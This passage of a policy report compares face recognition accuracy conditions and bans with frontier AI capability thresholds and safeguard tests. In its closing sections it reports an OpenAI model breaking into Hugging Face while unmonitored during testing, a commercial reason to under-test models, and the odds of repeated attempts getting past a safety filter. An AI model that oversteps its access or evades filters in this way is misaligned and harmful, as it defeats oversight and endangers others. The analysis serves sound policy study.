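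Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, received the police's privacy assessment on the day they announced the trial, one day before it began. Her office warned that it had not approved the project. The police replied that the law required them to submit an assessment but not to wait for permission. Ben Henderson, who chairs the Edmonton Police Commission, said the commission had reviewed the plan in September 2025 and raised no objection because it was only a test. Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, argued that the trial had no legal basis, and Henderson disagreed.

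Little is known about the trial's results. A "critical fault" stopped the matching for a week, and the police asked for three more weeks in January. When Biometric Update named the supplier in 2026, the police had published no error rates, overall or by group, and had still not issued the trial report that Henderson expected before any further step.

Axon's conditions were therefore measurable only in principle, since nobody put numbers on them. They bound only the company, which also decided when the technology had met them. Axon kept its promise not to deploy, if a silent trial doesn't count as deployment, but it went ahead with the trial without showing equal performance or waiting for the public process its board had asked for. A forecaster in 2019 could have guessed from NIST's trend that Axon could cite better accuracy within a few years, but not that the board would break up over a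 drone.

### The Police National Database

The third rule came from Britain's police chiefs and lasted about a month. Police across the UK search the Police National Database with an algorithm from the German company Cognitec. In 2022, tests by the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, showed that the algorithm produced more false positives for women than for men and that its performance varied between racial groups, as Wilding and Boffey reported. The ministry commissioned a fuller test from the National Physical Laboratory in winter 2023.

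The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes that test. The laboratory reused photographs of 401 volunteers from its earlier study of London's software and searched for them in a gallery of about 180,000 police custody images, balanced by sex and ethnicity. A photograph of the volunteer was in the gallery for 3,513 searches and absent for the other 3,914. With no match threshold, the algorithm put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513. The table below shows the results with a threshold, and its last five columns give FPIR.

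| Match threshold | Right person returned | Everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The row for 0.80, which made the headlines, implies that Black people faced about 137 times the false positive rate of White people. That ratio is unreliable because the standard error of the White rate is as large as the rate itself, as would happen if all the White false positives came from a single volunteer. The existence of a large gap is not in doubt, however, since the laboratory found it highly significant.

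If a police force had been required to meet Virginia's pass mark of 98% true positives in use, it would have had to choose one of the Cognitec algorithm's biased settings. The algorithm exceeds 98% at 0.80, where the gap between groups is plain, but falls short at 0.85, where the gap is smaller, and at 0.90, where there is no gap.

The people at risk are those whose photographs are in the database, because a false positive can make one of them a suspect. The laboratory pointed out that the mix of people police search for can matter more than the algorithm's bias, and it recalculated the results at a threshold of 0.70 as if searches followed the pattern of arrests. In that calculation, Black women would account for about 1% of the people searched for and 9% of the wrong people at the top of the list, Asian men for 7% and 27%, and White men for 69% and 29%.

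### The stricter setting and its reversal

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. According to documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered forces to raise the threshold to a level that greatly reduced the bias. The council reversed the order the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. According to the documents, the change made the system much fairer on race, age and sex but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

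How much the police lost depends on who was on the lists that disappeared. In the laboratory, moving from the loosest threshold in the table to the strictest removed about eight correct matches per hundred searches for people in the gallery. The fall from 56% to 14% is far larger. Either most of the missing lists contained only innocent people, and the police lost little of value, or real police images score so much lower than laboratory images that the strict threshold also excluded many culprits.

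The second explanation is probably partly right. The volunteers' photographs were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and the test included no CCTV stills. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2* attributes Police Scotland's few matches from 4,006 searches of the same database in 2023–24 to poor images. But the first explanation must also account for some of the loss. The national database holds about 19 million custody images, roughly a hundred times the laboratory's gallery, so innocent lookalikes would score above any given threshold more often than they did in the test. The council could have checked a sample of the lost lists to see which explanation was right, but nothing in the published account suggests that it did.

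The Home Office and the council would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use. Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that at the operational setting the algorithm returns the right person, if present, in over 99% of searches. If that figure comes from the laboratory's test, the table puts the setting at about 0.80 or looser. The inspectors found that 74% of searches in the year to March 2026 returned a possible match, which also suggests a loose setting. The two counts may not be comparable, but 74% is far above the 14% that the strict setting gave.

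In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the data protection regulator called it disappointing that the Home Office and police had not told it about the bias despite regular contact. As of November 2025, police had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but the association that represents elected police and crime commissioners said the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*.

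The software's age made the choice harder than it needed to be. The database received version 5.5 of Cognitec's product in November 2021. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, this version dates from 2020, and Cognitec had reached version 5.9 by the time the laboratory's report came out. NIST had recorded improvements in between, but none reached the police.

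The Home Office has bought a replacement, apparently from Idemia, since its *Facial recognition technology tests* lists a laboratory evaluation of an Idemia algorithm for the ministry's facial matching. It planned to test the new system in operation in early 2026. The ministry says the new algorithm "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation" in performance. The old algorithm also had such a setting for false positives, since it returned none for any group at 0.90. Police had used such a setting but gave it up because it produced too few leads.

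The old algorithm had a second problem at a threshold of 0.90, where it found 98% of Asian volunteers but only 87% of Black volunteers. A better algorithm could find nearly everyone at a threshold strict enough to protect innocent people, so police would miss few matches by using the fair setting. The accuracy trend therefore bears directly on this objection, although forces would still have to choose that setting.

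The council's condition was the easiest of the three to measure, because the laboratory had given at least its members error rates for each group at each threshold. It was also the weakest, because the council could withdraw it without telling the regulator or the public, and did so as soon as forces objected to its drawbacks.

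## When restrictions were lifted, kept or extended

Most of the bans and pauses that began between 2019 and 2021 set no accuracy condition, so better software could end them only if it changed decision-makers' minds. The dates when they were lifted, kept or extended are public and can be compared with NIST's error rates at the time.

Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022), a Reuters report, counted about two dozen American state and local governments that restricted face recognition from 2019 through 2021. The table covers some of the best known, along with three technology companies that stopped supplying the police in June 2020. A date in the status column shows when that status was last confirmed.

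| Who was restricted | Start | Change since | Latest known status | Reason given for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco departments | July 2019 | January 2020: may own devices with built-in face recognition but not use it | Banned, November 2025 | Departments need the devices for other work |
| California police, on body cameras | 2019 law | Expired at the end of 2022 | Lapsed | A bill to make it permanent failed |
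| Vermont police | 2020 | 2021: exception for child sexual exploitation cases | Banned with the exception, October 2025 | Backlog of seized devices |
| IBM | June 2020 | None known for its general-purpose product | Withdrawn | – |
| Amazon | June 2020, for one year | May 2021: extended until further notice | Paused, January 2024 | None |
| Microsoft | June 2020, until a national law | None known | Paused, 2024 | – |
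| Boston departments | June 2020 | None known | No expiry clause | – |
| Portland departments and private companies | September 2020 and January 2021 | None known | Private use banned, March 2026 | – |
| New Orleans police | December 2020 | July 2022: allowed for 39 listed crimes | Allowed for those crimes | Violent crime |
| Virginia local and campus police | July 2021 | July 2022: allowed; July 2026: permission expired | Banned again | Crime and usefulness to police; then an expiry clause |
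| Baltimore private companies | September 2021 | Expired 31 December 2022 | Lapsed | Council did not vote to extend it |

### New Orleans: crime, then live cameras

New Orleans passed its ban in December 2020, a month after a local news site revealed that the police had used face recognition despite years of denials. The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* (2020) reports that the law was much weaker than the council's first draft, which would have required approval, oversight and regular reports for every part of the city's surveillance system.

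The council reversed the ban on 21 July 2022 by four votes to two. Murders were at a multi-decade low when the council passed the ban, according to Police1, a news site for police officers, but Insurance Journal reported that killings had since reached numbers last seen in the mid-2000s, after Hurricane Katrina. Homicide reports over the two years before May 2022 were 67% higher than over the previous two, and the police superintendent, Shaun Ferguson, told reporters that solving these crimes required technology. In the City of New Orleans' *Mayor Cantrell Praises Passage of Facial Recognition Technology Ordinance* (2022), the mayor welcomed facial recognition as a tool that would help take dangerous criminals off the streets.

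Green, a Black council member with two Black sons, said that the list of permitted crimes and the procedures for ensuring accuracy were adequate safeguards. But these were procedures for officers to follow, and Green did not cite falling error rates. The American Civil Liberties Union of Louisiana replied that the software was biased by race and sex and that there was no evidence it would reduce violence.

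Two weeks later the council voted on further safeguards. The draft required police to get a judge's approval before each search request. The Lens' *Council passes 'guardrails' ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022) reports that the council dropped this requirement after the criminal court's judges objected that they needed to understand the technology better first. The council passed the remaining safeguards by six votes to none.

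Police use then went beyond what the council had allowed. Project NOLA, a non-profit run by a former officer, has more than 200 face recognition cameras at businesses and homes in the city. EPIC's *Project Dystopia* says that Project NOLA sent police live alerts about people on its watchlists, and that using them clearly violated the 2022 ordinance, which permitted only searches in specific cases of violent crime. EPIC campaigns against the technology, but its reading of the ordinance is plausible. In August 2026, Current Affairs' *"AI-Powered" Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know* described the city as still under face recognition cameras.

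The official dates are therefore a poor guide to what police did. Police used the software before the ban while denying it, and after the repeal they used live alerts without permission. They also wanted the software before the accuracy gains of the early 2020s, so those gains are unlikely to have created the demand.

### Vermont: one kind of crime

Vermont's legislature imposed its moratorium in 2020 as part of a package of police reforms. By February 2021 the attorney general's office wanted an exception for investigations of child sexual exploitation. Matthew Raymond, a detective who led the state's task force on internet crimes against children, testified that police had used the technology "for years and years" and that the moratorium had worsened a yearlong backlog of seized material (VTDigger, 2021).

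Tom Burditt, vice chair of the House Judiciary Committee, said the House had acted because the technology could be inaccurate and biased, and that it still identified people of colour less accurately. He nevertheless supported the exception, under which police would search only devices they had already obtained, looking for pictures of alleged perpetrators or possible victims.

Vermont's legislators did not need to wait for face recognition to make fewer errors before allowing police to search a suspect's laptop for pictures of a known child, because a false match in that search does little damage. An officer who gets a picture of another child has wasted a few seconds, whereas a false match in a search of millions of licence photographs for an unknown robber may lead to the arrest of the wrong man.

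The state ACLU pointed out that the draft did not clearly stop police from searching for unknown suspects, and the committee's chair said legislators would close that gap. House members also resisted the attorney general's request for the draft to cover homicide, sexual assault and kidnapping. MultiState's *Vermont AI Policy Overview*, a policy tracker, still listed both the moratorium and the exception in October 2025.

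### Bans that ran out

Baltimore's ban was harsher than Portland's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Baltimore City's Ban on Facial Recognition Now in Effect* (2021) notes that the Baltimore ban added criminal penalties for private companies, and Blank Rome's *Baltimore Bill Is Most Draconian Facial Recognition Ban Yet* gives the maximum as 12 months in jail. The ordinance exempted the police entirely. It was set to expire at the end of 2022 unless the council voted to extend it for five years.

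The council took no action, and the ban ended on 31 December 2022 (Hunton, *Baltimore's Ban on Private Sector Use of Facial Recognition Technology Expires*). In November 2023 two council committees discussed replacement bills that would have limited police use of face recognition to serious crimes and required the city to evaluate its software for accuracy. Biometric Update's *Baltimore considers bills to restrict facial recognition use by police, businesses* reports that neither committee voted.

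California's 2019 ban on face recognition in police body cameras expired under an end date that state senators had added to the law. CPO Magazine's *Facial Recognition Bans Begin To Fall Around the US* reports that an attempt to make the ban permanent failed. Jennifer Jones, a lawyer at the ACLU of Northern California, blamed police departments for exploiting fear of retail theft.

Legislatures don't have to explain why they let a law expire, so nobody can rule out that some members in Baltimore or California thought the software had become good enough. But a forecaster didn't need to know their reasons. The most likely end date was the expiry date written into each law from the start, and both laws ended on that date. Virginia's permission also expired on its scheduled date, which brought back a ban.

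### The bans that stayed

San Francisco loosened its ban within months, but the change did not let anyone use face recognition. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition, Retention, and Use of Surveillance Technology* (2019) let departments keep products with built-in face recognition, such as modern phones, if they needed the other functions, could not delete the face recognition and did not use it. All 11 supervisors voted for the change.

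In March 2024, San Francisco voters passed Proposition E, which let the police try new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy to the Board of Supervisors, and keep using it after that unless the supervisors voted to disapprove. Under this rule, police began a pilot of tracking tags that they fire at cars. The supervisors approved the tags about 17 months later in *Police Surveillance Technology Policy for Electronic Location Tracking Devices* (2026).

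The trial year does not apply to face recognition. In the city code from the San Francisco Board of Supervisors, as it stood in November 2025, subsection (c) contains the trial year and subsection (d) contains the face recognition ban. The ban overrides the rest of the chapter apart from the exceptions it lists, and subsection (c) is not one of them. San Francisco's voters therefore gave the police more freedom with surveillance equipment in general but left the face recognition ban unchanged.

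*Portland bans private companies from using facial recognition technology* (Wray, 2020) reported that both of Portland's bans passed unanimously. In March 2026, the city code still contained the private-sector ban, the right of anyone the ban protects to sue for at least $1,000 a day, and the statement that the technology falsely identifies women and people of colour "on a routine basis". No part of the law depends on whether that statement is still true, so the city has never had to check it.

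Boston's council also voted unanimously for its ban, the City of Boston announced. The ban still allowed police to use face recognition in specific criminal investigations if the data did not come from city-owned cameras (Dorchester Reporter, 2020).

### The companies' pauses

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft made their announcements between 8 and 11 June 2020, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd. IBM told Congress it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition software. Amazon barred police from using Rekognition for one year and hoped this would give Congress time to write rules. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until the country had a law grounded in human rights to govern it.

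None of them named an error rate. Amazon had defended Rekognition's accuracy against criticism from the ACLU two years earlier, so it was very unlikely to have been waiting for a better score.

Amazon's pause was due to end in June 2021. In May, the company extended it until further notice and gave no reason. Congress had passed no law in the meantime. In January 2024, after the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition, Amazon said it had not relaxed its moratorium on use by police departments.

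The Baltimore and Amazon restrictions both had end dates. Baltimore's would end unless somebody acted, but Amazon had to choose publicly whether to start selling to police again. If Amazon had let the year run out, it would have been in the headlines. Extending the pause was presumably easier, however well the software worked by then.

Microsoft had said it would lift its restriction only after a law was passed, and in September 2026 the sponsors of the federal moratorium bill were still trying to pass it. In 2024 Microsoft also barred American police from using its OpenAI service for face recognition. IBM's withdrawal was narrower than it sounded. In 2023 IBM won a British government contract for a biometric matching platform that was to include faces, and said the contract was consistent with its 2020 commitments.

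### The same figures, different decisions

Errors in NIST's mugshot searches halved about every 2.2 years between 2020 and 2025. That rate gives a rough idea of how much the software had improved by the time each restriction was lifted or, if it wasn't lifted, by the last date it was known to be in force.

| Restriction | Years elapsed | Fall in mugshot search errors |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia ban, lifted | 1.0 | 27% |
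| Baltimore ban, expired | 1.3 | 34% |
| New Orleans ban, lifted | 1.6 | 39% |
| California body camera ban, expired | About 3 | 61% |
| Amazon pause, still in place | 3.6 | 68% |
| Portland private-sector ban, still in place | 5.2 | 81% |
| San Francisco ban, still in place | 6.4 | 87% |

The restrictions that ended did so after smaller improvements in accuracy than those seen under the restrictions that remained. This pattern is almost inevitable, because bans that survive last longer and errors have more time to fall, so it isn't evidence that accuracy gains prolong bans. But the restrictions in the table did not end at a common level of improvement. New Orleans's ended after errors fell 39%, while San Francisco's remained after they fell 87%.

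Comparing places on a single date avoids the problem, because every council and company could read the same NIST tables. In July 2022 New Orleans and Virginia let their police use face recognition. San Francisco, Boston and Portland did not, and Amazon and Microsoft did not let police use theirs. West Lafayette, Indiana, had no ban and had recently rejected one twice in six months. Its mayor, a former police officer, cited the technology's value in investigations, and the councillor who proposed the bans thought people were reacting out of worry about police morale. New York City's attitude changed with its mayor. Bill de Blasio had called for more caution, but his successor, Eric Adams, said a month after taking office in 2022 that police could use the technology safely under existing rules.

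Accuracy may still have helped to get restrictions lifted. The Reuters report said that recent studies had eased lawmakers' reservations, and it mentioned NIST's results and a Department of Homeland Security test that found little variation by skin tone or sex. In the same month as that test, the General Services Administration reported that major tools disproportionately failed to match African Americans. But the Security Industry Association's *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022) put crime in its headline, and the group was lobbying for rules that would allow police use. Lashrecse Aird, who had led the campaign for Virginia's ban, said companies wanted the replacement law as a model for defeating bans across the country.

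Most likely, crime and police demand put repeal on the agenda, and better test results gave hesitant legislators a reason to vote for it. If so, improved accuracy helped supporters of repeal but did not predict when repeal would come. Crime does not clearly explain which bans were lifted either, since the surge was national and most of the bans in the table outlasted it.

These are very few cases to draw a rule from. Three of the relaxations, in New Orleans, Vermont and Virginia, came with stated reasons. Even if accuracy was the main reason in none of them, and they were a random sample, it could still be the main reason in up to 63% of all such decisions at the 95% confidence level, because the chance of finding no such case among the three would then be 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37, or about 0.05. They are not a random sample, because they influenced one another and are the cases that reporters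 and lobbyists talked about. The evidence is enough to reject the claim that falling error rates reliably end restrictions, but not to show that they never do.

### Britain, where the rules came afterwards

British police began live trials of face recognition in 2016, when no ban was in place and no specific law permitted them. Courts imposed constraints later, followed by ministers.

Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, sued South Wales Police over cameras that he said had scanned him in 2017 and 2018. On 11 August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour on three grounds. The rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force's data protection assessment was deficient as a result. The force had also breached its equality duty as a public body by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or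 sex. The court rejected Bridges' argument that the use was disproportionate.

Only the ground about bias concerns errors. The court faulted the force for never checking whether the software was biased, but did not find that it was. Using a more accurate algorithm would not have met the force's duty to check if nobody had tested it. The National Physical Laboratory's later test with volunteers supplied the kind of evidence that had been missing.

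The next major challenge was to the Met. Big Brother Watch (2025) said it was supporting an anti-knife-crime worker, apparently Shaun Thompson, whom police had wrongly stopped and detained. The Met won in 2026. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the High Court found that the force's policy complied with human rights law and contained clear, precise and effective safeguards. The Met therefore won on the point that South Wales Police had lost, which was how tightly its rules bound its officers.

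The force's commissioner, Mark Rowley, nonetheless made accuracy central to his response. He cited 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in 2025, none of which led to an arrest, and said the question was no longer whether to use the technology. On 2 July 2026 the London Assembly voted by 14 to 3 to support continued use, in a motion that repeated those figures and called the cameras "increasingly incredibly accurate". This is the clearest case in the record of elected politicians citing a falling error rate as a reason for their vote, though they were voting to continue existing use rather than to lift a ban.

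Rowley also warned the government not to over-regulate. On 4 November 2026 it announced new rules anyway, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026):

- An independent watchdog will advise on standards and, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology.
- Police technologies must undergo rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, gender and race.
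- A specific law will require that police use be proportionate and based on intelligence, so that cameras go only where officers believe wanted people could be.
- Statutory codes of practice will set standards for the police and, separately, for private users such as shops.

The announcement sets no maximum error rate, so it is unclear how much bias a test may find before police must stop using the technology. The rule about location could matter more. The railway pilot produced no correct alerts, probably because so few people on its watchlist walked past. A strict version of the rule would have stopped or moved that pilot, but a lax one would change little because wanted people "could be" at almost any busy station.

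The same announcement promised wider use of face recognition. The government is spending £11 million to triple the number of live facial recognition vans, and in 2027 police will be able to adopt a new algorithm for retrospective searches, which the Home Office calls highly accurate and free of bias. The Home Office credits the fixed cameras in Croydon with 173 arrests and reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% on the previous year, but there is no comparison area to show how much of that fall the cameras caused. In Britain, then, both use and regulation of face recognition grew as accuracy improved.

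### Objectors after false alerts became rare

Big Brother Watch responded in 2025 to a Met report that counted ten false alerts in a year, and did not dispute the count. Jasleen Chaggar, the group's legal and policy officer, objected to the three million scans, which she said risked making London "feel like an open prison". She said that most people the cameras flagged were not wanted for arrest, that 80% of those wrongly flagged were Black, and that Parliament had never passed a law on the technology. She wanted the government to stop its use.

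Only the complaint about race concerns errors. The number of scans grows when a force trusts its cameras enough to use them more. The complaint about who was flagged concerns the watchlist, which at the Met also includes people under court orders, so even a perfect algorithm would flag them. The November 2026 plan would address the complaint about the missing law if Parliament passes it.

American campaigners gave a similar mix of reasons. In May 2022, EPIC (2022) and a coalition led by Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, urged New Orleans to keep its ban. They cited racial bias, harm to civil liberties, the risk of data breaches and the lack of a demonstrated effect on crime. Os Keyes, a researcher at the University of Washington, told Reuters that Virginia's accuracy rule was better than nothing, but compared it to tackling police brutality by checking that the gun isn't racist.

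### Which kind of resolution came

If an objection is resolved when developers fix the fault behind it, the objection to average error rates was largely resolved. By 2026 the best algorithms had far lower error rates on mugshots than when the bans began, and false alerts from London's cameras were rare. But unequal false matches and arrests after bad searches persisted.

Restrictions were lifted much less consistently. New Orleans and Virginia repealed their bans, though Virginia's local police have since lost permission to use face recognition again. Vermont made one exception to its ban, and the bans in Baltimore and California lapsed. San Francisco, Portland and apparently Boston kept their bans, and Amazon kept its pause past the date it had set. The best way to forecast when a restriction would end would have been to check its text for an expiry clause and then follow the number of local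 murders.

Objectors who were satisfied by better accuracy are the hardest to find. The ACLU, EPIC and Big Brother Watch all continued to object after the software improved. Burditt, the Vermont legislator, accepted one use of the technology because it was narrowly limited, but he still called the software less accurate for people of colour. William Gross, the Boston police commissioner who had said he would reconsider when the software was 100% accurate, retired in January 2021, seven months after he testified.

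## What the record implies for frontier AI rules triggered by test results

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, also name a level of test performance in advance and say what will happen when a system reaches it, as Virginia's legislators and Axon's ethics board did. But the companies are usually testing for something dangerous, so reaching the level brings new restrictions rather than removing existing ones.

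### How the rules work

A rule triggered by test results sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. The developer tests its models for that ability. If the tests show that a model has it, or cannot rule it out, the developer is supposed to add safeguards, and to delay the model or stop work on it if the safeguards aren't ready.

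Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first policy of this kind in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still listed as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026), has four thresholds. One covers AI help that lets people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons, and another covers help that lets well-funded teams develop new types. The third covers AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The last covers AI that automates or dramatically speeds up the research of large expert teams, including research on AI itself.

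OpenAI tracks three areas of dangerous ability under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the top level is "Critical". A model reaches that level for cyberattacks if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also does so if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets, given only a general goal.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called critical capability levels, and the company runs early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a similar structure. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and signatories must define risk tiers and the safeguards for each. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate framework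 that explains how its practices fit the Code and California's frontier AI law.

The Code also requires signatories to estimate when they expect to have a model that goes beyond the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, which is the kind of forecast this report has been testing. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions. The face recognition record supports giving a range, since neither of the two reasonable trends of 2010 was reliable alone, but the right date fell between their forecasts.

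OpenAI's Astra model shows a rule of this kind in operation.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced |
|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber ability, and would slow development until safeguards were in place |
| 18 August | It had paused about two weeks of some training and was rewriting its framework |
| 1 September | It now believed that Astra met the Critical threshold |
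| 3 September | It released Astra with stronger protections |

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the first step, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the finding that the model was Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the release, 27 days after the first announcement. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features.

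An outsider with a perfect forecast of Astra's abilities could have predicted when the rule's restriction would begin, but not how long it would last. The length depended on how quickly OpenAI could build protections it considered good enough.

### Scores that restrict and scores that permit

Face recognition companies want high scores because they help sell the product, and they could send NIST a prototype that was better than the product on sale. An AI developer subject to a capability threshold has a commercial reason to prefer a low score. It could test a model with less effort than a determined user would put in, and so underestimate what the model can do.

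Anthropic (2026) lists lapses from the company's first year under the policy, including tests that left out basic techniques for getting the best from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or make several attempts. The company thought it was unlikely to have underestimated its models by much, but a weak test could lead a developer to report a low score honestly.

The phrase "cannot rule out" partly corrects for this, because a test that fails to find a dangerous ability no longer settles whether the model has it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model crossed its threshold for help with weapons, but it could no longer rule that out as it had for earlier models. As a precaution, it turned on a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which includes filters that screen requests and answers for weapons content and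 tighter security around the model itself. None of the face recognition rules had a comparable default. Under Virginia's clause, an algorithm qualified once it scored well on a relevant dataset, even if nobody had tested it on camera stills.

Once a developer has crossed a capability threshold, a safeguard evaluation tests whether its safeguards work. A good result permits use, as a good face recognition score was meant to. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) predicted that safety would depend increasingly on real-world safeguards. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, similarly argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse a system for cyberattacks or weapons depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them.

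| | Accuracy condition | Capability threshold | Safeguard evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a high score | Permits use | Triggers safeguards or a halt | Permits use |
| Score that suits the developer | High | Low | High |
| Result of a weak test | Poor software goes into use | A dangerous ability goes unnoticed | A poorly protected model goes into use |
| Example | Virginia's 98% true positives | OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks | Attempts to get past a filter on weapons questions |

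AI safeguards, like face recognition, can also produce mostly false alarms when what they are looking for is rare. A filter can block a legitimate request or let a dangerous one through, and its developer has to choose how strict to make it. Suppose one cybersecurity request in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million requests, it flags 95 malicious ones and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse.

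The effect of gallery size has a counterpart too. If each attempt to get past a filter succeeds with probability s, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − s)^n.

If a filter stops 99.9% of attempts, a person who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. That assumption is weak, as it is for face searches. Repeating the same trick 1,000 times works little better than trying it once. An attacker who learns from each failure will have a better chance than this calculation gives. A published rate of blocked attempts is therefore no more useful on its own than a false match rate without the size of the gallery.

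### Forecasting the date

Face recognition trends gave the best forecasts when the test stayed the same and the target was a number on that test. Anthropic gives forecasters neither a fixed test nor a target score. It writes in its current policy that it cannot yet give specific details in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. In October 2024 it had already stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, because they might miss new risks or prove too conservative. These reasons are sensible, and developers would learn little from an outdated test. But without a fixed test, forecasters have no series of scores to extrapolate and no number to use for E*, the target in the halving-time formula.

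Frontier tests also stop being informative much sooner than NIST's. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without special training. The best models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026. In November, an OpenAI model scored 100% with a setup adapted for the company's models and 70.3% with the standard setup. No company's safety policy depends on this test, but scores on a test of a dangerous ability could rise as quickly. A developer that evaluates its models every six months might see a score near zero, one intermediate score and then a perfect one, which is very little data for fitting a trend.

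A test that every new model passes can't measure how far a model is past the threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

Anthropic had met this problem by February 2026. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. METR reported in its updated review of the company's risk report that most of the relevant tests had reached their ceiling, and that Anthropic's finding rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

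METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in the months since its release. That is reasonable evidence, but it arrived after the decision it was needed for. Similarly, the first good evidence about live cameras in Cardiff came from 2,297 wrong alerts, after the cameras were already in use.

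A trend did do better in one recent case, which concerned safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways past its filters on chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match or beat what the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses, could find together. The company gave a target date of 1 January 2027, with moderate confidence. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished on 6 October, 229 days into the 316-day period.

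That forecast is respectable by the standards of the face recognition record, but it is only one forecast, and the people who made it controlled the work and judged the result. The goal also concerned the quality of the test. A better method of finding holes in a filter may make its measured performance look worse for a while, and a reader of the trend could easily mistake that for weaker protection.

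### From the test to real use

NIST's scores overstated accuracy on the street mainly because the photographs there were worse. Tests of AI models often understate what the models can do, since users may have better tools, more time and more attempts than the testers did. OpenAI describes what Astra can do "with the right tools and access." The two ARC-AGI-3 results differed by 30 points because the same model was run with different setups, much as changing the match threshold changed the miss rate of the same face recognition software.

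One OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data, while it was still being tested. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what it could do. So because OpenAI underestimated the model, it was not running the monitoring that might have caught that error.

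Any rule with a trigger can have this design flaw. If protections start only after a test finds danger, a test that misses the danger also keeps the protections from starting. OpenAI responded by making a form of monitoring mandatory when it trains its most capable models by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Automatic classifiers examine the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed.

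A safeguard result from one use provides little evidence about another. Anthropic's new method for finding weaknesses targeted filters for chemical and biological weapons, so its success is not evidence about filters against cyberattacks. NIST's figures for mugshots and television footage differed by far more than a factor of ten in the same years, and there is no reason to expect a small difference between kinds of misuse.

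### Who bears the errors

Boston objected mainly to unequal errors, and nothing in these rules clearly corresponds to that concern. Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophic risks, such as threats to human survival or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on social effects. This division is defensible, but a developer could meet every condition in the policy while its safeguards worked much worse for some people than for others.

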